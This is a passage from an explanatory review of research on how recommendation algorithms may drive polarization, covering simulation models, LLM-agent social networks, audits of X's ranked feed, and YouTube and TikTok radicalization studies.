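| **Popularity bias above 1** | Consensus: everyone clicks on the same item | Polarization: groups form, each with its own single item |

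Consensus remains possible in the polarized region, but it becomes very unlikely as the number of users or items grows. When α and β are both extremely large, each user sticks to the first item clicked, and all N users choose the same one of the M items with probability M^(1−N). For three users and ten items, this is 1%.

Standard collaborative filtering has α = β = 1, exactly on the boundary, where a lead neither grows nor shrinks on average. If each user depends only on their own history, the process is a Pólya urn, in which a coloured ball is repeatedly drawn and returned with another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect on the mix, but one colour does not have to take over. Users on this boundary develop favourites but still click on other things, and Bellina and colleagues consider it the best setting for a recommender.

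They compared the model with listening records from the music site Last.fm. Plays were spread broadly across artists, so they set β to 1 and found that an α close to 2 fitted best, though the match was only partial. The model leaves out listeners' own tastes, so even a good fit would not prove that recommendations had produced the pattern. "Polarization" here again means only a pattern of choices, since the items have no positions on any issue.

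### Loops that make people more alike

Other simulations found that the feedback loop makes users more alike. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated communities of 100 people with fixed preferences. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each person chose one item based on fairly accurate knowledge of their own taste and the item's place in the recommended list. Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to the user.

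The similarity of two people's choices was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. When the recommenders trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect soon faded. When the recommenders retrained every round on choices they had already influenced, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. It appeared both between people with similar tastes and between people paired at random. Among random pairs, recommending the most popular items had the largest effect, and matching items to users by their attributes had the smallest. Users who got less value from their choices generally chose more like their nearest neighbour.

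This does not rule out a widening gap between camps, because average overlap between random pairs can rise while the camps grow apart. In a population with two equal camps, if overlap within camps rises from 20% to 40% while overlap across camps falls from 10% to 5%, the average for random pairs rises from 15% to 22.5%. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the dominance of majority taste and the growth of niche echo chambers may both result from a recommender that relies too heavily on its current model of its users.

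Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, set up a similar loop using records of Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm listening by 366. They simulated two years of daily choices with eight recommenders that retrained every month. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing unaided.

At the end of the two years, music listeners with higher adoption rates had spread their plays more evenly over artists. The effect on shoppers was slight and differed between recommenders. Over time, however, individual consumption became less even at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop narrows what people consume, but consumption also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows recommendations. That narrowing must come from the rule for unaided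 choices, which draws 40% of the options from the user's own past favourites and 40% from items popular with everyone. Only differences between adoption rates can be attributed to the recommender, and the trends at different rates were similar.

The effect on similarity between users depended on the data. Among shoppers, overlap more than doubled for three of the eight recommenders as adoption rose from zero to full. Among music listeners, the largest increase was about 15%, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the far larger number of artists relative to listeners. A political feed dominated by a few national controversies might resemble the shopping data more than the music data, but neither dataset contains opinions.

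### Networks that split before opinions do

On social networks, people also choose whom to follow, and recommendations influence that choice. In *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026), 500 simulated people hold opinions between −1 and +1 and follow about 15 others each. They shift their opinions towards posts within 0.45 of their own and ignore the rest, a rule known as bounded confidence. Occasionally, they unfollow someone whose post falls outside that range and follow the author of a recommended post inside it.

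Zhao and colleagues compared a recommender that picks posts closest to the user's opinion with one that picks authors who share many contacts with the user. When people changed their opinions and their contacts at comparable rates, recommending by opinion tended to sort the network into like-minded groups before opinions drew apart. Recommending by shared contacts more often led opinions to draw apart first. The order also depended on the relative speeds of these changes, because people who changed their minds slowly had time to rearrange their contacts first.

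Populations whose networks split first almost always reached consensus eventually when people wrote only original posts, but a substantial share ended up polarized when people could also repost. A repost can carry an opinion that clashes with the reader's even if the reader agrees with the person who shared it. In these populations, people dropped contacts 34% more often when reposting was possible. Zhao and colleagues also found that small differences of opinion persisted when they would otherwise have faded.

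Recommending by opinion was not always worse. In populations that eventually agreed, it tended to prevent the temporary polarization that others went through. The order of events also matters when measuring real networks, because a researcher who surveyed one of these populations early might find sorted contacts but moderate opinions and wrongly conclude that the sorting was harmless.

### Creators who follow their audience

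Creators depend on recommendations for their audience, so they have a reason to change what they make. Several models explore what would happen if they did. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) represents every user and creator as an arrow of fixed length whose direction stands for taste or style. A user likes a creator's content if the angle between their arrows is less than 90 degrees and dislikes it if the angle is greater. Content that a user likes turns the user's arrow towards the creator's, and content the user dislikes turns it away. Creators' arrows also turn towards users who like their work and away from those who don't.

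Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator always has a fixed minimum chance of reaching every user, and arrows do not turn too fast, the population almost certainly ends in one of two states. Either all arrows point in nearly the same direction, or they form two bundles pointing in opposite directions. This holds for any number of taste dimensions.

This happens because a user who turns away from a creator turns towards the point directly opposite that creator. If a creator's arrow is 120 degrees from a user's, the opposite point is 60 degrees away on the other side. Each creator therefore draws users towards one end or the other of a single line. The proof shows that from almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations would bring everyone close to a common line, and that the population never leaves such a state. Since every recommendation has some chance of occurring,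 one such sequence eventually occurs. The proof doesn't establish how quickly this happens, so it could take far longer than any platform will exist.

Jiang and colleagues found continual random exploration to be the best remedy for runaway interests in a single user. In this model, however, even a small share of random recommendations satisfies the theorem's condition and so guarantees that the population ends in consensus or in two opposite camps. Adding a reward for varied recommendations does not prevent this outcome either.

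Showing each user only the k most relevant creators can prevent a split into two large camps. With 50 creators and k = 5, up to ten smaller groups can persist indefinitely, and Lin and colleagues found in experiments that this kind of limit reduced polarization. The population as a whole is then diverse, but each user in a ten-group population still sees only creators from one group.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. In its model, users move towards recommended content and their friends' opinions, but remain partly attached to their initial opinions. Creators move towards their audience. A recommender that always offered the creators closest to a user's opinion produced distinct clusters of users, each around a few creators.

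Schüepp and colleagues' alternative chooses content close to the average opinion of everyone within a certain number of steps in the user's social network. In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, averaging over three steps greatly reduced the clusters while satisfaction stayed high. Averaging over six steps reduced satisfaction much more. They define satisfaction as closeness between the content and the user's opinion, so any recommendation other than the closest one lowers it by definition, even if the user enjoys reading a well-argued opposing article.

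### Attraction or repulsion

The two creator models give conflicting results on wider exposure mainly because they assume different kinds of influence. Users in Lin and colleagues' model move away from content they dislike, while those in Schüepp and colleagues' model move towards whatever the recommender shows them. Araújo (2026) tested this assumption in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* by switching repulsion on and off within one model.

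Araújo, an independent researcher, simulated 200 people who had opinions from −1 to +1 and divided their attention between people nearby and a feed. In the version without repulsion, people moved towards opinions less than 0.3 from their own and ignored the rest. Connections made regardless of opinion merged about seven local clusters into three or four, while a feed that favoured similar opinions kept groups separate, in line with the familiar argument against filter bubbles.

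With repulsion, people also move away from opinions in the feed that are at least 0.9 from their own. The population soon forms two blocs at opinions y and −y. If a share p of a person's feed comes from the other bloc, the blocs move outwards at the speed

dy/dt = 2ληpy

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the feed and η is the strength of repulsion. The factor 2y is the distance between the blocs, since more distant posts repel more strongly. Araújo compared three feeds with λ = 0.6 and η = 0.4. One favours similar opinions, one ignores opinions, and one favours controversy by preferring posts about 0.8 away from the user's opinion. The speeds in the table follow from the formula when the blocs stand at ±0.6.

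| Feed | Share from the other bloc at ±0.6 | Outward speed at ±0.6 | Final variance of opinions (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours similar opinions | 0.8% | 0.002 | 0.66 |
| Ignores opinions | 50% | 0.144 | 0.98 |
| Favours controversy | 99.8% | 0.287 | 0.89 |

Now the feed that ignores opinions polarizes people most, and the one that favours similar opinions polarizes them least, because it hides the posts that would repel them. The controversy feed pushes the blocs apart fastest at first but slows down near the extremes, where the other bloc's opinions are too distant to fall within the range it favours. Favouring similar opinions only delays polarization. By Araújo's formula, blocs under that feed would take about 850 units of time to move from ±0.6 to the extremes, but the simulation ran for only 80. Under the feed that ignores opinions, they would take about two units.

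Both versions of the model are mathematically sound, but they support opposite feed designs. A simulation of this kind can prove that a mechanism is sufficient to polarize a population under stated conditions, but it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect among a platform's users, because the result depends on numbers the modeller chooses, such as the 0.9 threshold and the strength of repulsion. Araújo describes the evidence for repulsion as mixed. Longitudinal studies of social networks support it, while controlled laboratory experiments have found little sign that people move away from opposing views.

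### Agents that read and write

In these models, a polite post and an insulting one have the same effect if they take the same position on an issue. Some researchers now replace the influence formula with language models, which write posts in the role of users and determine how far each post changes the reader's opinion. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform on which such agents could post, repost and follow one another. Engagement partly shaped the feed, because posts from accounts an agent did not follow were more likely to appear if other agents had reposted them often. Partisan echo chambers formed, and the most partisan agents gained disproportionate attention. Six remedies, including a chronological feed, brought modest improvements at best, and some made certain problems worse.

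*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, October 2026) isolated the effect of recommendations by simulating 100 agents discussing remote work over 200 steps. At each step, one agent wrote a post, and each recipient's language model chose the recipient's new position from 11 levels between −1 and +1. Without recommendations, only an agent's contacts saw its posts. The researchers compared this baseline with two kinds of recommendation, one that added 200 permanent connections to the network and one that showed each post to four extra agents. Both kinds selected agents either by shared contacts or by a combination of network distance and similar opinions.

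After 200 steps, the variance of opinions averaged 0.64 in the baseline and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with recommendations. But recommendations also gave agents more posts to read. On average, the runs with recommendations reached the baseline's total number of exposures after 113 steps. At equal numbers of exposures, the increase in variance was 0.04 to 0.08. Part of the increase at 200 steps therefore came from showing agents more posts rather than from choosing similar people.

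The remaining differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.15, although starting each set of runs with the same network and opinions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The experiment also had no condition in which the recommender chose people at random. Such a condition would show whether similarity matters at all once the number of posts is equal. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes led to less polarization than moderate numbers did, possibly because they brought more people with different opinions into contact.

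In a separate test, the agents responded to tone. They read a post in favour of remote work that conflicted with their own opinion. When the post was neutral in tone, 53% of responses moved towards the author's position. When the researchers added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed, 27% did, and the average shift fell from 0.23 to 0.06. None of the numerical models in this section can represent this effect of tone.

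The agents' reactions to each other came from the language models, not from programmed rules of attraction or repulsion. After reading a message from the opposite side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% of cases with a DeepSeek model, 31% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40% with GPT-4o-mini. They sometimes became more extreme even after reading a more moderate message from their own side. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues regard it as an open question how closely such agents resemble people. The choice of language model therefore affects how often opposing posts backfire in a simulation, and these rates have yet to be compared with human responses.

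## Audits of what X selects for its users

Researchers have to collect real feeds to learn what X shows people, because in a simulation the modeller decides which posts exist. In the usual audit, they compare the ranked "For You" feed with the chronological feed from the same account at about the same time, to see what ranking adds to the user's own choice of whom to follow.

### Twitter's experiment with political parties

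Twitter made the largest comparison itself. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group of nearly two million daily users to study tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They defined amplification as

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

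At 0% the tweets reached both groups equally, and at 100% they reached twice the share of ranked-feed users.

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (Conservatives 167%, Liberals 43%) and Britain (Conservatives 176%, Labour 112%). In Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, which counts against the common belief that ranking favours extremes.

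Huszár and colleagues found no link between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. The party-level and individual results can both hold because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. If two members of one party used to reach the same 100 people and now reach 200 different people each, their party's reach grows from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. If two members of another party used to reach separate audiences and now both reach the same 200 people, their party's reach stays at 200, an amplification of 0%.

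The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds also saw what people with ranked feeds chose to share. But it only measures how widely politicians' tweets spread, and a party can gain reach without the camps moving apart or disliking each other more. Researchers had to examine the content of posts to connect ranking with hostility.

### What ranking added to 806 feeds

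Milli and colleagues audited X's ranked feed in February 2023. Their browser extension copied each participant's feed behind an overlay, so that participants didn't see the tweets before the survey. For each tweet, participants then judged the emotions it expressed and reported their own. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated its leaning, said whether its author expressed hostility towards the other side, and reported how it made them feel about each side.

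| Participants' judgement | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's own anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about the in-group | +0.08 |
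| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The effects are given in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much each judgement typically varies in the chronological feed. For example, if 10% of chronological tweets had a yes-or-no trait, a rise of 0.24 SD would bring the share to about 17%. The effects on partisanship and hostility are therefore modest but far from trivial, and the effect on anger is about twice as large.

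Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a platform wants people to come back. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets, so they do not depend only on partisan readers' sense of what counts as hostile.

The last two rows of the table show that participants wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. This suggests that engagement may not always reveal what people want.

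The drop in feelings about the out-group is the closest this audit comes to measuring polarization. It reflects the momentary reactions of people answering the same questions about some 20 tweets in a row. The effect might fade within the hour, or a few memorable tweets might matter more than the average of all of them. The participants were crowd workers who agreed to install an extension. About 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a national election survey. However, the out-group result held separately for left-leaning and right-leaning participants.

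A French audit from the same winter had a similar result. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared what volunteers saw with everything that the accounts they followed had posted. Toxic tweets (insults, threats and obscenities) made up about 2.2% of those posts, and their share of the volunteers' feeds was 49% higher. Across the platform, toxic tweets also drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, which would explain why a system that predicts engagement selects them.

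### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used their survey to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and it left readers happier.

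Most of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their out-group. The new feed also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. When asked what they want, people may say they want fewer attacks on their own side.

This result may not apply to every feed of this kind. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the twenty tweets, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tested a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. Many tweets tie when there are only three possible scores, so a tie-breaking rule can have a large effect.

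Evidence from outside politics is more encouraging. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt better off with the second and were more willing to pay for the service. Platforms already use some such signals. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that adding survey answers to a ranking can improve user retention. But these answers are scarcer than clicks and so harder to predict, and rankings still rely mainly on engagement.

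### Opponents at their worst

Twitter's ranking showed participants in Milli and colleagues' study tweets from political opponents, often ones attacking the participants' own side, and participants thought less of their opponents after reading them. Ranking tweets by what participants said they wanted removed many of the opponents' tweets from the feed. This suggests that the ranking's main problem was not a filter bubble, which would have hidden the other side.

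Ranking could give readers a badly distorted idea of an opposing camp without reducing contact between camps. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the opposing camp writes 1,000 posts and 50 of them are insulting. If ranking makes an insulting post five times as likely to appear as any other, insults will make up about 21% of the camp's posts in the feed, although they are only 5% of what the camp wrote. Adding more of the camp's posts using the same ranking would not correct the distortion.

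Bouchaud and colleagues found some evidence of filter bubbles on Twitter. For left and centre-left volunteers, the platform amplified like-minded accounts by about 21% and reduced the visibility of the right-leaning accounts they followed by 31%. For the 33 centre-right volunteers, it reduced the visibility of accounts close to their own views by 24% and amplified accounts further to the right by 88%, with wide margins of error. There were too few far-right volunteers to analyse. A ranked feed can apparently narrow one person's range of views and expose another to more extreme ones. These patterns alone don't show how the two camps will feel about each other, because that depends on which posts people see as well as how many.

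### Personal values and the role of replies

Whereas Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked what people care about in life. The study recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, matching national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A survey measured how much each user cared about 19 basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human ratings then scored the posts for the same values.

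The researchers estimated how strongly each value expressed in posts from followed accounts was associated with X promoting those posts into the For You feed. X tended to promote posts expressing conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, and to demote posts expressing caring, dependability and concern for nature. They compared these associations with users' own values using a rank correlation, which is +1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

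| Users' own values compared with | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | +0.302 | no party difference | no party difference |
| Values that X amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but X tends to select posts from those accounts that clash with those values. The clash is mild on average. In a replication, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans.

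Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the pattern. Over the following 24 hours, the values in posts that participants liked and reposted matched their own fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and +0.06 among Republicans. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 weights had counted them far more heavily than likes. The researchers suggest that Democrats argue with posts they object to, and the system learns from those replies to show them more such posts.

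This part of the evidence is thin. The analysis had 961 reactions with value scores from 149 people, so 6.8% would be roughly 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test. The correlations also appear to use one set of amplification figures for the whole sample, so they would compare each user's values with X's general tendency rather than with that user's own feed. If so, the party gap could have a simpler explanation than a personal loop, because a ranking that promotes tradition, conformity and security for everyone will fit Republicans' priorities better.

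Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that he could not say why the effect was larger for Democrats. X might carry more right-wing content, or Democrats might be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded publicly to the study and agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts written to provoke anger). He said that the extra weight for replies to friends' posts, introduced the month before, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Confirming the size of that drop would require an outside audit.

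In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) let users set how much weight their feeds gave to different values. Stanford HAI acknowledges in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that feeds based on people's stated values could do little more than echo their personal tastes.

### Test accounts that read but never reply

Volunteers' feeds reflect years of activity on X, so an auditor can't separate what they believe from clicking habits shaped by X's recommendations. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 1,120 new accounts operated by GPT-4o. Each account played one of 14 fixed characters, built from census data and a survey typology of American voters. For 24 days starting on election day in November 2024, the accounts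 browsed the ranked feed in some sessions and the chronological feed in others.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% |
| Sets groups against each other | 14.0% | +32% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (not significant) |

Toxic posts rose from 3.9% to about 5.4% of the feed, and posts that set groups against each other rose from 14.0% to about 18.5%. Toxic content was 80% more common in the ranked feed for left-leaning accounts but did not change significantly for right-leaning accounts. Right-leaning posts increased by a similar amount in both camps' feeds, and left-leaning posts fell by 17% in the feeds of right-leaning accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that X amplified conservative content in 2023.

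Right-leaning accounts got something like a filter bubble, while left-leaning accounts were shown more posts from the other side and more abuse. But Morosini and colleagues report toxicity and political leaning separately, so the extra abuse did not necessarily come from the right.

These accounts could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, but they never wrote anything. Arguing with opponents in replies therefore can't explain the toxic posts shown to the left-leaning accounts, unless the system was learning from real users who resembled them, as collaborative filtering does. The accounts were new, and their instructions pushed them to do something active at least once every five posts, so established users may have had different feeds.

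### What the ranked feed is compared with

All these percentages depend on the baseline. Suppose 2% of posts from accounts a user follows are toxic, compared with 6% of posts from strangers. A feed that draws half its posts from each source, with no preference for toxicity, will be 4% toxic. This is an amplification of 100% relative to the chronological feed, but of zero relative to the whole pool.

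| Audit | Baseline | Can strangers' posts affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Feeds of other users, chosen at random | Yes |
| Milli and colleagues | Ten newest posts from followed accounts | Yes |
| Morosini and colleagues | Chronological feed in separate sessions | Yes |
| Bouchaud and colleagues | Everything followed accounts posted | No |
| Epstein and colleagues | Posts from followed accounts | No |

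The wider comparison is more useful to someone deciding which tab to open, since the ranked feed includes strangers' posts. The narrower comparison is better for testing whether the ranking itself favours hostility. The French result is especially informative here because toxic tweets gained 49% among posts from followed accounts alone, which an influx of strangers can't explain.

The chronological feed also has a bias, because it gives more space to accounts that post more. Among the accounts that Bouchaud and colleagues' volunteers followed, the most active tenth wrote more than half of all tweets. Ranking reduced the share of very active accounts and promoted those that post little. Ranking has also shaped the chronological feed over the years, because people follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed and write the kind of post that does well there. If users have learned to write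 angrier posts, those posts appear in both feeds, and comparing the feeds misses that part of ranking's effect.

Ranking can make two feeds clearly different without being the main influence on what a person sees. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections, found that ranking changed the partisan balance of feeds and the amount of low-quality information in them. Those effects were small compared with the differences between accounts that followed left-leaning networks and those that followed right-leaning ones.

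### Since the move to a Grok-based model

The feeds in all these audits date from 2024 or earlier, before X rebuilt its ranking around a model derived from Grok. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable audit of the new system by early December 2026.

Reading X's published code is no substitute for auditing what X shows its users. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points where running code depended on something X had withheld, including the ranking models and the instructions given to Grok. The release allowed Grok to label posts as spam, low quality, or politically left, right or neutral, but did not define these terms. A comment in the code states that the political label does not affect recommendations, and they found nothing in the release that contradicted this. The weights that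 X has since published fill one of the gaps, but Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that any preference for one camp's posts would now lie in what the model learned from users' reactions.

X's feeds also keep changing. In July 2026, X fixed a fault that may have been filling feeds with posts from accounts people did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). An audit that ran through that month would have combined data from two rather different versions of the feed.

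The closest thing to a recent measurement is a November 2026 count by the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, in a post that Szántó (2026) reshared. The group captured one person's feed six times over two days and, using its own definition, judged 36% of the 2,101 posts from accounts he did not follow to be antisemitic, against 2.8% of the 709 posts from accounts he followed. The gap is large, but it comes from a single feed, whose owner works with the group. Someone who campaigns against antisemitism may open and reply to such posts far more often than most people do, and a system that predicts engagement could easily treat that as interest.

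## YouTube and TikTok: bots, browsing records and viewing experiments

Critics of YouTube believe its recommendations lead people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, a process known as going down a rabbit hole. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known version of this claim in a 2018 *New York Times* article, which described recommendations leading from videos of Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of the time people spend watching, so even a slight push towards extremes could matter.

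In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish recommendations that become increasingly extreme from a filter bubble, in which someone who watches conservative videos gets more videos that are similarly conservative.

### The pathway study of 2019

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined 349 channels with about 331,000 videos and 72 million comments. It compared ordinary media channels with three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" were academics and podcast hosts who discussed controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied embracing them, while the "Alt-right" supported ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers treated commenting on Alt-right channels as a sign of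 radicalization. They thought this reasonable because only 5 of the 900 comments they checked by hand criticized the video.

Year after year, many users who had commented only on channels in the two milder communities began commenting on Alt-right channels, and they came to make up a significant share of the commenters there. This happened much less among users of ordinary media channels. But comments don't show why people moved towards the extreme. They might have followed a recommendation, clicked a link from a friend, or seen a channel's owner as a guest on one they already watched.

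Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated viewers who followed five of them at random. Of the simulated viewers who started at an Alt-lite channel, about 4% came across an Alt-right channel through YouTube's lists of related channels, but only about 0.05% did through video recommendations. Even the lower figure is probably too high for a viewer without a viewing history, because the simulation ignored the more than 75% of video recommendations that led outside the channels in the study. However, the researchers collected recommendations without personalization, and they warned that a regular viewer of such channels might see something completely different.

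YouTube announced changes in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content, and later said that the time people spent watching such content through recommendations had fallen by half. Later studies therefore can't settle whether Tufekci was right about the YouTube of 2018.

### What YouTube offers a partisan viewer

*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 trained bots to study how YouTube personalizes its recommendations. Each bot watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five groups, ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded its homepage, opened a new video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

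The researchers estimated each video's slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) these people followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people sharing a video follow 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, its slant is +0.5. Videos below −0.6 count as very left, and those at +0.6 or above count as very right.

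| | Very-left bots | Very-right bots |
|---|---|---|
| First homepage video from the bot's own group | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First eight homepage videos from its own group | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight homepage videos from the other side | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Average slant of own-group videos, start of trail | −0.75 | +0.77 |
| Average slant of own-group videos, end of trail | −0.79 | +0.79 |

The homepage figures show a partial filter bubble, with many like-minded videos but also some from the other side. There is hardly any sign of a rabbit hole. The average slant moved by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale two points long, which Haroon and colleagues considered too little to matter. The preprint *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) had reported shifts of 0.05 and 0.06 and described the recommendations as "increasingly radical", a conclusion the published paper dropped.

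It did report that very-right bots got 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start. But the share of such videos had already reached 1.7 times its starting level after one step, and it was below that by the twentieth. The trails began with videos drawn at random from all five groups, so much of the initial jump probably came from the system returning to what the bot had watched in training.

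Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth and then declined. Yet 36% of the bots came across at least one. Such small shares are compatible with the 36% figure, since a viewer who follows 20 recommendations, each with a 2% chance of being from such a channel, has about a 33% chance of meeting at least one. The list includes the Intellectual Dark Web, socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon, so many of these encounters may have been fairly mild.

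The recommendations leaned right. For bots trained on centrist videos, the first homepage recommendation was a right or very-right video 44% of the time and a centrist one 30% of the time. A small group of bots that watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right material got homepages that leaned heavily right. Audits of X found a similar lean.

### TikTok before and after its sale

Researchers have also found a partisan lean on TikTok, reported in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). TikTok viewers have less opportunity to avoid a skew than YouTube viewers do, because TikTok's main feed plays one video after another instead of presenting a menu.

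TikTok's American business has since changed hands. The Chinese government had approved the sale of a large part of it by December 2025, according to Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025), a hostile account of the deal. Techdirt wrote in July 2026 that the former owner, ByteDance, still held 19.9% and that users had never needed to switch to a new app. The new owners could still change the recommender within the same app, as X did when it replaced its ranking model. The skew measured in 2024 may have grown, shrunk or reversed, and researchers would have to repeat the audit to find out.

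### Who watches extremist channels

People can ignore recommendations that bots are programmed to follow. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched and what YouTube recommended to them. Participants installed the extension between July and December 2020. The researchers relied on experts and earlier studies to label channels "alternative" (broadly anti-woke) or "extremist" (mostly far right).

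About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Chen and colleagues had survey answers from 2018, before the study began, for most participants. They estimated that those with the highest scores for hostile sexism would watch 51 minutes of extremist videos a week, compared with a few seconds for those with the lowest. The 51-minute estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 7 to 353 minutes.

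People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos. Of these views, 47% came from outside YouTube, for example from links on other social networks, compared with 41% of views of ordinary videos. The difference was clearer for alternative social networks such as Gab or 4chan: 9% of views of extremist videos followed a visit to one.

The researchers then counted rabbit holes directly. They started with every case where someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video and added conditions one at a time.

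| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

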